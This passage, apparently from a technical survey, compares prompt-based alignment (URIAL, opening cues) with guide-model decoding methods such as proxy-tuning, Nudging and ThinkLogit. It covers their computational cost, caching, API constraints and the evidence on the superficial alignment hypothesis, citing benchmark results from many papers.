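operations per new token, or 2% of the base model's own work. The model stores keys and values in eight groups of 128 numbers per layer, at two bytes per number, so the cached prompt occupies

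$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \times 1011 \approx 0.33 \text{ GB}$$

All users can share one copy of the prompt's keys and values, but the guides need their own for every conversation. Llama 2's 7B models store keys and values less compactly than the 70B model, so two 7B guides together use about 1 MB per token, three times as much as the 70B model. With thirty simultaneous conversations of 1,000 tokens each, the guides' caches would take up more memory than their weights.

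### A 13B base model

The guides need the same amount of computation when the base model is smaller, so their share of the total rises. With a 13B base model, adding them more than doubles the computation.

| | 70B base model | 13B base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, operations per token | 140 billion | 26 billion |
| Added by two 7B guides | 28 billion (20%) | 28 billion (108%) |
| Added by the cached prompt | 2.7 billion (2%) | 0.8 billion (3%) |
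| Base model's weights | 140 GB | 26 GB |
| Guides' weights | 28 GB | 28 GB |
| Cached prompt | 0.33 GB | 0.83 GB |

The cached prompt takes more memory in the 13B model because that model also lacks the compact storage.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, proxy-tuning the 13B model brought little improvement for the computation it added. The combination needs 54 billion operations per token, nearly four times as many as the 7B chat model alone. Compared with that model, it raised the win rate on open-ended instructions from 82.5% to 83.4% and accuracy on GSM8K from 23.0% to 26.4%. Smaller guides add less computation, and the one-billion-weight OLMo 2 pair adds only about a quarter to that of Llama-3.1-8B.

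### Reading the prompt without a cache

The objection to long prompts is stronger if the server reprocesses the prompt for each question. Processing a 1,011-token prompt takes about 142 trillion operations on a 70B model, five times as many as generating a 200-token answer.

The delay is much shorter than this suggests, because a model can read all the tokens of a prompt at once but has to write an answer one token at a time. Liu and colleagues timed Llama-2-70b-chat on five Nvidia A100 processors. When the model wrote eight tokens, lengthening the prompt from 8 to 512 tokens increased the time from 0.86 to 1.26 seconds. Writing 512 tokens took 55.7 seconds, or about 0.11 seconds per token. At these rates, reading the whole URIAL prompt would take about 0.8 seconds and writing a 200-token answer about 22 seconds, so even an uncached prompt would add only about 4% to the wait.

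That estimate applies to a machine that handles one request at a time. A busy server combines many requests to keep its processors fully occupied, so five times the arithmetic could reduce how many users it can serve, and caching matters most there.

### Measured running times

Liu and colleagues compared proxy-tuned models with Meta's chat models of the same size. Times are in seconds per answer, with the slowdown in brackets.

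| Prompt and answer length | 13B: chat / proxy-tuned | 70B: chat / proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 512 tokens | 16.35 / 41.55 (2.54×) | 55.73 / 88.17 (1.58×) |
| 512 and 8 tokens | 0.33 / 0.76 (2.32×) | 1.26 / 1.79 (1.42×) |
| 8 and 8 tokens | 0.26 / 0.63 (2.45×) | 0.86 / 1.40 (1.63×) |

The slowdowns are larger than the arithmetic predicts (about 2.1 times for the 13B model and 1.2 times for the 70B) because the software ran the three models one after another, and even a small model has many layers that must run in order. A 7B Llama 2 model has 32 layers, so the two guides together add 64 to the 70B model's 80. Running the models in parallel avoids most of the delay. In a pilot test, this made proxy-tuning about as fast as a tuned model, but it used three processors instead of one.

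Fei and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown for Nudging. With prefix caching, Llama-2-70b guided by Llama-2-7b-chat wrote text at 0.87 times the speed of the base model alone, so an answer of the same length took about 15% longer.

Most of this extra time probably goes into generating the guide's tokens, 16 at a time, of which the software usually keeps only one word. If the guide supplies ten words in a 100-token answer, it may generate 160 tokens to do so. Each takes about a tenth as long as a token from the 70B model, so together they add as much time as 16 more base-model tokens, or about 16%, close to the measured 15%. A shorter look-ahead would take less time but give the guide less control over when to stop.

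Proxy-tuning could also save time by running the small models less often. Liu and colleagues found that it changed the base model's top-ranked token at only 13.5% of positions on GSM8K and 24.6% on ToxiGen, the test with hateful statements. They suggest looking for an efficient way to select those positions. Steering only the first few tokens had limited success because the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition.

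Answer length can affect the amount of computation more than any of these overheads. If a base model finishes a 200-token answer and then generates new questions until it reaches a 512-token limit, it does about two and a half times the necessary work. A reliable stop rule can therefore save far more computation than the 2% that attention to the prompt adds.

### The 18.6-fold difference

Fei and colleagues also compared the running times of guide methods on 100 GSM8K questions with Gemma 2 models. Nudging took 286 seconds, averaging the two models' probabilities took 3,026 seconds (10.6 times as long), and proxy-tuning took 5,330 seconds (18.6 times as long).

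In this test, the software reached the models through an API, which accepts a request and returns text or probabilities. Averaging needs probabilities from both models to choose each token, so it sends two requests per token. Proxy-tuning sends three. Nudging can request 16 tokens at once from the base model, keep those above the confidence threshold, and then request the next word from the guide. Fei and colleagues estimate that Nudging sends each model about one request for every ten tokens.

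A 200-token answer takes about 400 requests with averaging, 600 with proxy-tuning and 40 with Nudging. If speed depended only on the number of requests, averaging would be 10 times as slow as Nudging and proxy-tuning 15 times as slow, which is close to the measured results.

Without prefix caching, each request took more computation because the model had to reread the question and the unfinished answer. For a 200-token answer written one token at a time, each model would reread about 20,000 tokens of its own answer. Software that keeps the models in memory and caches their work avoids this by reading each token only once.

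The API version of Nudging wastes a lot of computation too. If the third of 16 tokens falls below the threshold, the software discards that token and the 13 after it. On open-ended requests, it discarded 47.5% of the tokens that Gemma-2-27b wrote and about three quarters of those from Llama-2-70b and OLMo-7b. Nudging was still fastest because speed depended more on the number of requests than on the number of tokens.

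The separate timings with models held in memory are a better guide to how slow each method inherently is. Nudging took about 1.15 times as long as an unguided 70B model, and proxy-tuning took 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as a tuned one. The hardware and software differed, but these results suggest proxy-tuning is perhaps a third slower than Nudging, rather than 18 times slower.

### Prefix caching in current software

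Prefix caching was already possible when Lin and colleagues proposed it for URIAL, and it is now a standard feature. vLLM is a popular open-source program for running language models. Its documentation page *Automatic Prefix Caching* calls the technique "almost a free lunch" because it saves computation without changing the output. vLLM caches text only in full blocks. With 16-token blocks, it could reuse 1,008 of the 1,011 tokens in URIAL's prompt and would reprocess the last three with each question. When memory runs short, it removes the least recently used blocks first, so a prompt in constant use should stay in the cache.

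Commercial prices give a rough idea of what it costs to reuse a cached prompt. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prompt for at least 30 minutes. Reusing it costs a tenth of the normal price on most of these models and a twentieth on several of the newest. If 1,000 questions use the same prompt before it expires, the prompt costs about 101 times its normal price in total at the one-tenth rate, instead of 1,000 times. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that caching can cut the wait for the first token by up to 80%, though a prompt of URIAL's length would probably save less.

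URIAL's 1,011-token prompt is just too short for this discount, although that count comes from a different tokenizer. OpenAI caches only prefixes of at least 1,024 tokens on these models, and Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, requires the first 1,024 tokens to be identical. OpenAI recommends lengthening a short prompt if enough requests will reuse it, and adding a few words to one of URIAL's examples would probably suffice. OpenAI's current models are already aligned and don't need URIAL, so this matters mainly to developers who want a similar discount from a company that hosts open base models.

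### Access to probabilities

A prompt works with any service that accepts and returns text, while both guide methods need token probabilities and a service that can continue a half-written answer. Fei and colleagues report that most commercial services returned at most the five most likely tokens. That is enough for Nudging but may not be for proxy-tuning, because the lists from its three models might share no tokens.

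OpenAI's interface now returns probabilities for up to 20 tokens per position, but only for some models. Microsoft's 2025 documentation lists token probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. A developer reports the same restriction for the GPT-5 series in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's user forum.

A developer could in principle run proxy-tuning without seeing the large model's logits. Some services accept a "logit bias", a number that the server adds to a chosen token's logit before sampling. Microsoft allows values from −100 to 100. The developer could calculate the difference between the two small models' logits and send it as a set of biases. But the difference changes with each token, so every token would need a new request, the same requirement that made proxy-tuning so slow in Fei and colleagues' test. According to Microsoft's documentation,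 its reasoning models also don't support logit bias.

These limits matter less than they seem to, because companies rarely sell access to base models. OpenAI offered two, babbage-002 and davinci-002, and its *davinci-002* describes them as not trained to follow instructions. Its *Deprecations* lists September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for both. Most people who want to steer a base model therefore have to use one with downloadable weights. If they run it on their own hardware, they have access to every logit.

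### Other requirements

| | URIAL | Proxy-tuning | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra models | None | Two | One |
| Information from the base model | Text | All logits, or at least a long list | Probability of the top token |
| Shared vocabulary | Not needed | Needed, unless the software works in bytes | Not needed |
| Context space | 1,011 tokens | Almost none | Almost none |
| Work in advance | Write and test a prompt | Find or train a guide with a matching base version | Find a guide and choose a threshold |

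Context space was a serious concern in 2023. Llama 2's context window holds 4,096 tokens, and URIAL's standard prompt fills a quarter of it. The version with eight examples fills half, while the one-example version needs only 543 tokens. On a newer model with a 128,000-token window, the standard prompt uses less than 1%. Guides can limit conversation length more than the prompt does on such a model, because each guide has to process the conversation too. A Llama 2 guide can process only 4,096 tokens, even if the base model can process more.

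Writing a prompt takes little computing power but can take a lot of testing. As OLMo's refusals showed, each new base model needs at least a quick check. A systematic search takes more testing. When Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for one additional example, the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench alone would have required 8,000 answers, each graded by GPT-4. A developer does this testing once per base model, whereas a guide adds computation to every answer.

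Using a guide avoids training costs only if someone has already trained a suitable one. Many exist for common languages and general chat, but a group working in a less common language, or with its own rules about what to refuse, may have to train its own. This is still much cheaper than training the large model. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their 7B models on four A100 processors, but used 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips for the 70B versions. With Nudging, the group could keep the same guide when it changed base models.

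## Whether small stylistic changes favour a prompt

A prompt usually costs less to run than a guide model, and there is also a theoretical argument that it should be good enough. The argument draws on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which dates from a 2023 paper called *LIMA*. Its researchers had turned a base model into a capable assistant with only about 1,000 example conversations. As Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, recount, the hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. Lin and colleagues' token counts seemed to confirm this. Written out in steps, the case for a prompt is:

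1. Alignment training changes the base model's choice of token at only a few positions.
2. The tokens at those positions are stylistic.
3. The base model already has the knowledge and skills that a good answer needs.
4. A prompt can set the style, so a prompt is enough.

Researchers have tested all four steps. They hold fairly well for ordinary chat and for refusing harmful requests, and much less well for mathematics.

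### Few changes also make a guide cheap

Fei and colleagues built Nudging on the same finding that alignment changes few words. This lets a small guide model write a tenth of the text and leave the rest to the large base model. If alignment changed every second word, the guide would have to write most of the answer and the base model would contribute little. Sparse changes therefore help both methods and don't favour either.

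Where the changes fall in the answer matters more than how small they are. Greetings, refusals and the start of a numbered list all come early, where a prompt has the most influence. A guide is better suited to changes scattered through a long solution, because it can alter the output at any point.

Nudging also needs the changes to fall where the base model is uncertain, which depends on the aligned model's training. In *Sparse but Critical*, the SimpleRL version of Qwen2.5-32B mostly departed from the base model at uncertain positions, but the DAPO version also overrode choices the base model was confident in. Nudging would never use its guide model at those positions. Sparse changes therefore don't guarantee that Nudging will work, and with Llama 3 it often scored below the guide model alone.

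Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, using an analogy from chess. A weak engine might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but knowing which moves to change, and what to play instead, could be very complicated. The remaining 5% amounts to two moves in a 40-move game, and two blunders are enough to lose.

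Changing a few tokens in a language model's solutions can make more of them correct. On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, Qwen2.5-32B solved about 5% on its own. In *Sparse but Critical*, replacing an average of 13 tokens per solution with the SimpleRL model's choices raised this to more than 14%, slightly more than the SimpleRL model itself solved. But the experiment used the trained model to find those positions and fill them. Someone writing a prompt would have to get the same effect without seeing the solution.

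### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues went on to show that part of the change really is simple. They wrote three rules that score every token in the vocabulary, turned the scores into probabilities, and multiplied these by the probabilities from Llama-2-7B:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $w$ is a candidate token, $x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to 1. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding logits, so this is the same operation as proxy-tuning, with a short table of numbers in place of the two small models. Adding a score of $r$ to a token's logit multiplies its odds relative to an unaffected token by $e^r$.

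| Rule | Score added | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| End the answer | 15 × (length ÷ 250), to the end marker | Odds about 400 times higher after 100 tokens |
| Adjust 15 fixed tokens | −3 to −6 for eight tokens, +1 for seven | "I" keeps less than 1% of its odds |
| Avoid repetition | −1.5, to every token already used | Odds fall to about 22% |

The eight penalised tokens include "I", "We" and "should", which base models often used when they wrongly declined to answer, and chat-format symbols that the model tended to copy. Most of the seven favoured tokens are for layout, such as bullets, heading marks and line breaks. The seven also include the exclamation mark, for a positive tone.

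With these rules, the base model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. Its opponent was a copy of Llama-2-7B that Hewitt and colleagues had fine-tuned on the 1,030 *LIMA* examples. When the researchers removed one rule at a time, the win rate fell to 16.3% without the fixed token adjustments, 14.3% without the repetition penalty and 10.4% without the rule for ending the answer, which was therefore the most valuable. Any decoding software could include that rule and the repetition penalty, so a good deal of the difference between a bare base model and a tuned one is not in knowledge or manner of answering.

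The rules achieved about half of the 50% win rate that would mean the two models were equally good, against an opponent with no preference training and very little fine-tuning. Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of the paper's three sample answers, an explanation of kickball, to be really good. The 15 fixed adjustments are the same for a recipe and a legal question, and the other two rules depend only on the answer's length and the words already used. Closing the remaining gap probably takes changes that depend on the question. Example answers and a guide model can both provide these, but the experiment included neither.

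### Matching answers to questions

The same paper has stronger evidence that base models can already answer questions before fine-tuning. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on only the answers from *LIMA*, with each question left blank. This model won 43.3% of comparisons against a version fine-tuned on the questions and answers together. Its fine-tuning data didn't show which answer went with which question, so it must have learned most of that in pre-training.

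Given an instruction, the base model Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the answer to some other instruction 80.4% of the time. After instruction tuning, the figure was 77.4%. However, the base model gave even higher probability to text that wasn't an answer. Its existing ability to match answers to instructions helps explain why Zhao and colleagues' prompts worked nearly as well with answers alone as with matched pairs.

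Training on a single narrow task had a similar effect. A Llama-2-7B trained only on grade-school mathematics problems won 23.7% of comparisons on general requests, and one trained only on poems won 22.9%. The poetry model replied in ordinary prose when asked how the US states got their names. The exception was the model trained on chess games, which nearly always wrote out a chess game and won 2.1% of comparisons.

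These results make it plausible that a short prompt can bring out assistant behaviour. They are weaker evidence about the quality of the content, because they come from 7B models, open-ended requests and an automatic judge.

### How much a shallow change recovers

The retrained last layer that Chen and colleagues gave Llama 2's base models produces the logits

$$(W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x)$$

where $f_b(x)$ is what the earlier layers compute from the text $x$, $W_b$ is the original last layer, and $\Delta W$ is the only part that the training changes.

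Chen and colleagues also ran URIAL on the same tests. The table shows how much of the chat version's improvement over the base model each method recovered, calculated from their scores.

| Test | Last layer: 7B / 13B | URIAL: 7B / 13B |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (toxic answers) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| AdvBench (harmful answers) | 100% / 100% | 89% / 94% |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative) | 94% / 67% | 21% / 56% |
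| GSM8K (mathematics) | 53% / 62% | 6% / 43% |

For toxicity and refusals, the URIAL prompt did almost as well as the retrained layer, which supports the argument for a prompt. On the other two tests, URIAL missed a large part of even the shallow improvement from retraining one layer, especially with the smaller model. So a particular prompt can fail to produce a change even when one layer can make it. However, URIAL is a general chat prompt, and a prompt with worked problems would have been a fairer test of what prompting can do for mathematics.

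In the bakery problem, a customer buys doughnuts, cupcakes and cheesecakes. The last layer's better layout led the base model to the right method, but the model still made an arithmetic error. Instead of giving a one-line answer, it correctly worked out the cost of each item as $204, $160 and $330, then added them up to $894 instead of $694.

Chen and colleagues also made a nearly direct comparison between a prompt, URIAL, and a guide model. They trained a linear formula to predict, from the 7B base model's highest logits, how the 7B chat model's logits would differ, and then applied it to the 13B base model. The formula is in effect a guide model reduced to one table of numbers. It scored 16.8% on GSM8K, against 17.7% for URIAL, and 55% on TruthfulQA, against 50%. It gave no harmful answers on AdvBench, while 5% of URIAL's answers were harmful. The two methods were therefore about equal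 in mathematics, and the formula did slightly better elsewhere. Both fell well short of the 13B chat model, which scored 32.4% on GSM8K and 71% on TruthfulQA.

Fine-tuning on a small set of harmless-looking examples made Llama-2-7b-chat answer 96% of harmful requests. The URIAL prompt reduced this only to 93%, whereas the formula reduced it to 8%. The example refusal in the prompt seems to have little effect on a model that has learned to comply.

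### The shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues think the debate has suffered from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "format". They replace them with a measure of information. Suppose a developer has a model with weights $\theta$ and wants to reach a score of at least $\delta$ on a task $T$. The task's complexity, given that model, is the length of the shortest program that does it:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

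$P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model. On this account, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, for many tasks, having a pre-trained model reduces the program needed from a very long one to a short one.

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. All of these count towards its length, but standard software libraries do not. The researchers compress prompts and examples with the model itself, so text that the model predicts well takes up little space. Nobody can calculate the true minimum length, because a shorter program might always exist, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it.

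With a program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, the base model Olmo3-32B solved 72.2% of GSM8K. Without a program, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Most of the shortest programs were prompts, so these two probably were as well. If so, a few lines of text can substantially improve a base model's performance.

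However, longer programs did better. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe the gains from prompts as modest overall. Fine-tuning on a subset of the training data gave the best results at medium lengths, and small sets of extra weights gave the best results at the longest. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of 151 kilobytes. Olmo3-7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%, and about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. No practical prompt holds that much compressed information. Shorter programs may exist, but on present evidence a prompt can hold only the part of alignment that takes the least information to specify.

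After post-training, extending the programs beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. The best GSM8K score for SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Some of this gain may reflect practice on the test, because the developers had included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval.

The study did not include guide models. Its measure, program length, is the amount of information a method adds to the base model. By that measure, a 7B guide would count as a 14-gigabyte program, compared with half a kilobyte for a prompt. Program length doesn't measure the work or money a method takes, and a developer can download the guide in minutes without having to discover any of the information in it.

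This definition also changes what the hypothesis implies. *LIMA* linked superficiality to format, and critics tested the hypothesis on that basis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that a handful of fine-tuning examples was enough to set a model's style, but its performance in mathematics and multi-step question answering kept improving with more examples. The paper calls the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar division in a one-billion-parameter model, where minimal fine-tuning taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

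Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that reaching a good score on a task can take little information, even if reaching the best score takes much more. They also see no reason to equate "superficial" with the last layer, as Chen and colleagues did. When they retrained only that layer, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. Their version of the hypothesis is easier to defend, but it gives less support to prompting, because a short program may change reasoning steps as well as style, and the shortest program that reaches a given score may not be a prompt.

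### When "Wait" is more than style

The claim about stylistic tokens is harder to defend for reasoning models. Li and colleagues found that disagreement did not fade as the response went on, and concluded that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions, even though they found most disagreement at sentence openings that look stylistic, such as "wait" and "perhaps".

One decoding method based on this pattern has a 32B reasoning model write the first few words of a sentence and a much smaller model finish it. A setting controls how many sentences the large model opens. On four sets of difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, the method kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance and cut computation by 30% to 50%. This shows that brief, repeated interventions can preserve most of a reasoning model's advantage, but the guide here is the large model, so the result does not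 show that a small guide can do the same.

If the important words were only a matter of style, a simple rule for inserting them should work too. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* on 120 AIME problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained by reinforcement learning.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, answer begins with "Alright" | 13.2% |
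| Base model, "Wait" inserted by a rule | 4.5% |
| Trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Borrowing the trained model's choice at about 4% of positions recovered 90.5% of the gain. The opening word alone recovered 35%, so most of the gain depended on later choices. One rule inserted "Wait" when the base model wrote a section heading straight after a formula, because the trained model often paused there. This halved the base model's score. Inserting "Wait" by rule after an "Alright" opening scored even lower, at 0.3%. The trained model used "Wait" nearly six times per response, so the word itself did no harm, and its value depended on whether there was something to check.

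Most of the borrowed tokens weren't reasoning cues. In 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had never solved in 16 attempts, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, while words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up about 2%. The chess objection applies here because the changes were few and mostly looked harmless, yet no simple rule that the researchers tried could reproduce them. However, the model that supplied the tokens was as large as the base model and ran at every step, so a small guide might choose worse tokens.

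### ThinkLogit

In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) introduce ThinkLogit, which applies the proxy-tuning formula with an alpha of 1 to a large model, Qwen2.5-32B. The guide is a small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on long solutions written by its much larger reasoning model, R1. The scores are averages over eight attempts per problem.

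| Test | 32B model alone | 1.5B guide alone | ThinkLogit | 32B model fine-tuned on R1's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 75.4 |

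The average rose 7.5 points, from 35.0 to 42.5, a relative improvement of 21.5%. The average gain is about 5 points over whichever of the two models did better alone on each test. On AIME 2025, nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the guide. Still, the combination beat both models on every test, which proxy-tuning had often failed to do on programming with Llama 2. The combination closed about 30% of the gap to the 32B model fine-tuned on R1's solutions.

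In one published example, the two models together solved a polynomial problem that each got wrong alone. The guide answered 100 and the large model answered 55. Under ThinkLogit, the large model began writing a program, abandoned it because it would not work, and reached the correct answer, 15, by another approach. Across the six tests, words associated with backtracking and checking were almost absent from the large model's own solutions but frequent in the steered ones.

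Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues made only a limited comparison of ThinkLogit with prompting. When they put one long worked solution in the large model's prompt, its answers became longer and less accurate. They also tried to make the model continue by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to finish, using the instruction-tuned version because the base version performed poorly. The model often repeated its conclusion. The main experiments did not include URIAL or a prompt with several worked problems.

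Results from a single example are weak evidence about how well prompting works. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, found that the quality and length of example solutions could change base models' scores substantially. Longer examples generally helped on MATH-500, but on harder problems examples could restrict how long the model reasoned, so the developers left them out. ThinkLogit's lead over a prompt with one long example may therefore partly reflect a poor example, or examples being poorly suited to very hard problems.

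The more serious omission is an opening cue, which needs no examples. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, beginning the answer with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay" raised Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers found such cues by testing 20 likely openings on 30 problems and keeping the one that led to the most consistent answers, so the search needs no answer key. Qwen2.5-32B is older and might respond less, but until someone tries a cue on it, we can't treat ThinkLogit's 7.5 points as a gain over the best prompting.

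### Whether the reasoning is already there

Defenders of prompting can reply that reasoning is also latent in the base model, and there is good evidence for this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved every problem at least once in 64 attempts, and on average 23.5% of its attempts succeeded. Training had made the model more likely to give correct solutions that it could already produce, though the same paper finds that longer training can add modest improvements of its own.

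Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, came to a similar view. They looked for directions in a base model's internal activity that each produce a particular reasoning behaviour, such as checking a result. While the base model wrote, the reasoning model determined when each behaviour was switched on. This recovered about 76% of the reasoning models' advantage when those models were trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% when they were fine-tuned on another model's solutions. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to teach a model when to use abilities it already has, while fine-tuning on a stronger model's work can add new ones.

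ThinkLogit's main guide is a fine-tuned model, so it may have supplied habits that Qwen2.5-32B lacked and that would be hard to draw out with a prompt. Guides trained by reinforcement learning can also help, and *RAST* (2025) applies the same formula with them. In ThinkLogit's only test of such a guide with the same 32B model, the gain was 2.9 points on each year's AIME. That guide was trained on a single problem, so it was not a strong example.

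Other researchers think reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it does so by improving simple skills until the model can chain them into solutions that the base model could not reach. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), regards the question as unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on the base model. Training makes success more reliable where the base model already succeeds sometimes, and may produce new abilities near the limit of what it can do.

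Even if the ability is latent, a prompt may not bring it out. A user normally wants one answer, not 64. In Venhoff and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning model had to run alongside the base model to supply the timing, which is much more like using a guide than writing a prompt. The opening cues are evidence in favour of prompting, since the base model managed its own timing after a good start. On Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, a cue brought the base model roughly level with its trained version, even on AIME 2024. On Qwen3-4B, the similar cue in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* recovered only about a third of the gain. Problem difficulty can't fully explain the difference. The models, their training and the permitted answer lengths also differed, and nobody has yet separated these causes.

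In a recent base model, much of the ability that a short cue brings out comes from reasoning examples that developers added to the training data. In the data that Olmo-3-7B saw late in pre-training, "Okay" opened 83% of the artificially generated reasoning examples. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* describes a shorter rerun of that training stage with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout. Beginning an answer with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% when the data had not been edited. "Okay" had helped somewhat even before this stage, so the examples were not the only source of its effect. Llama 2's base models, on which researchers first tested the case for a prompt, were trained before adding such examples became common.
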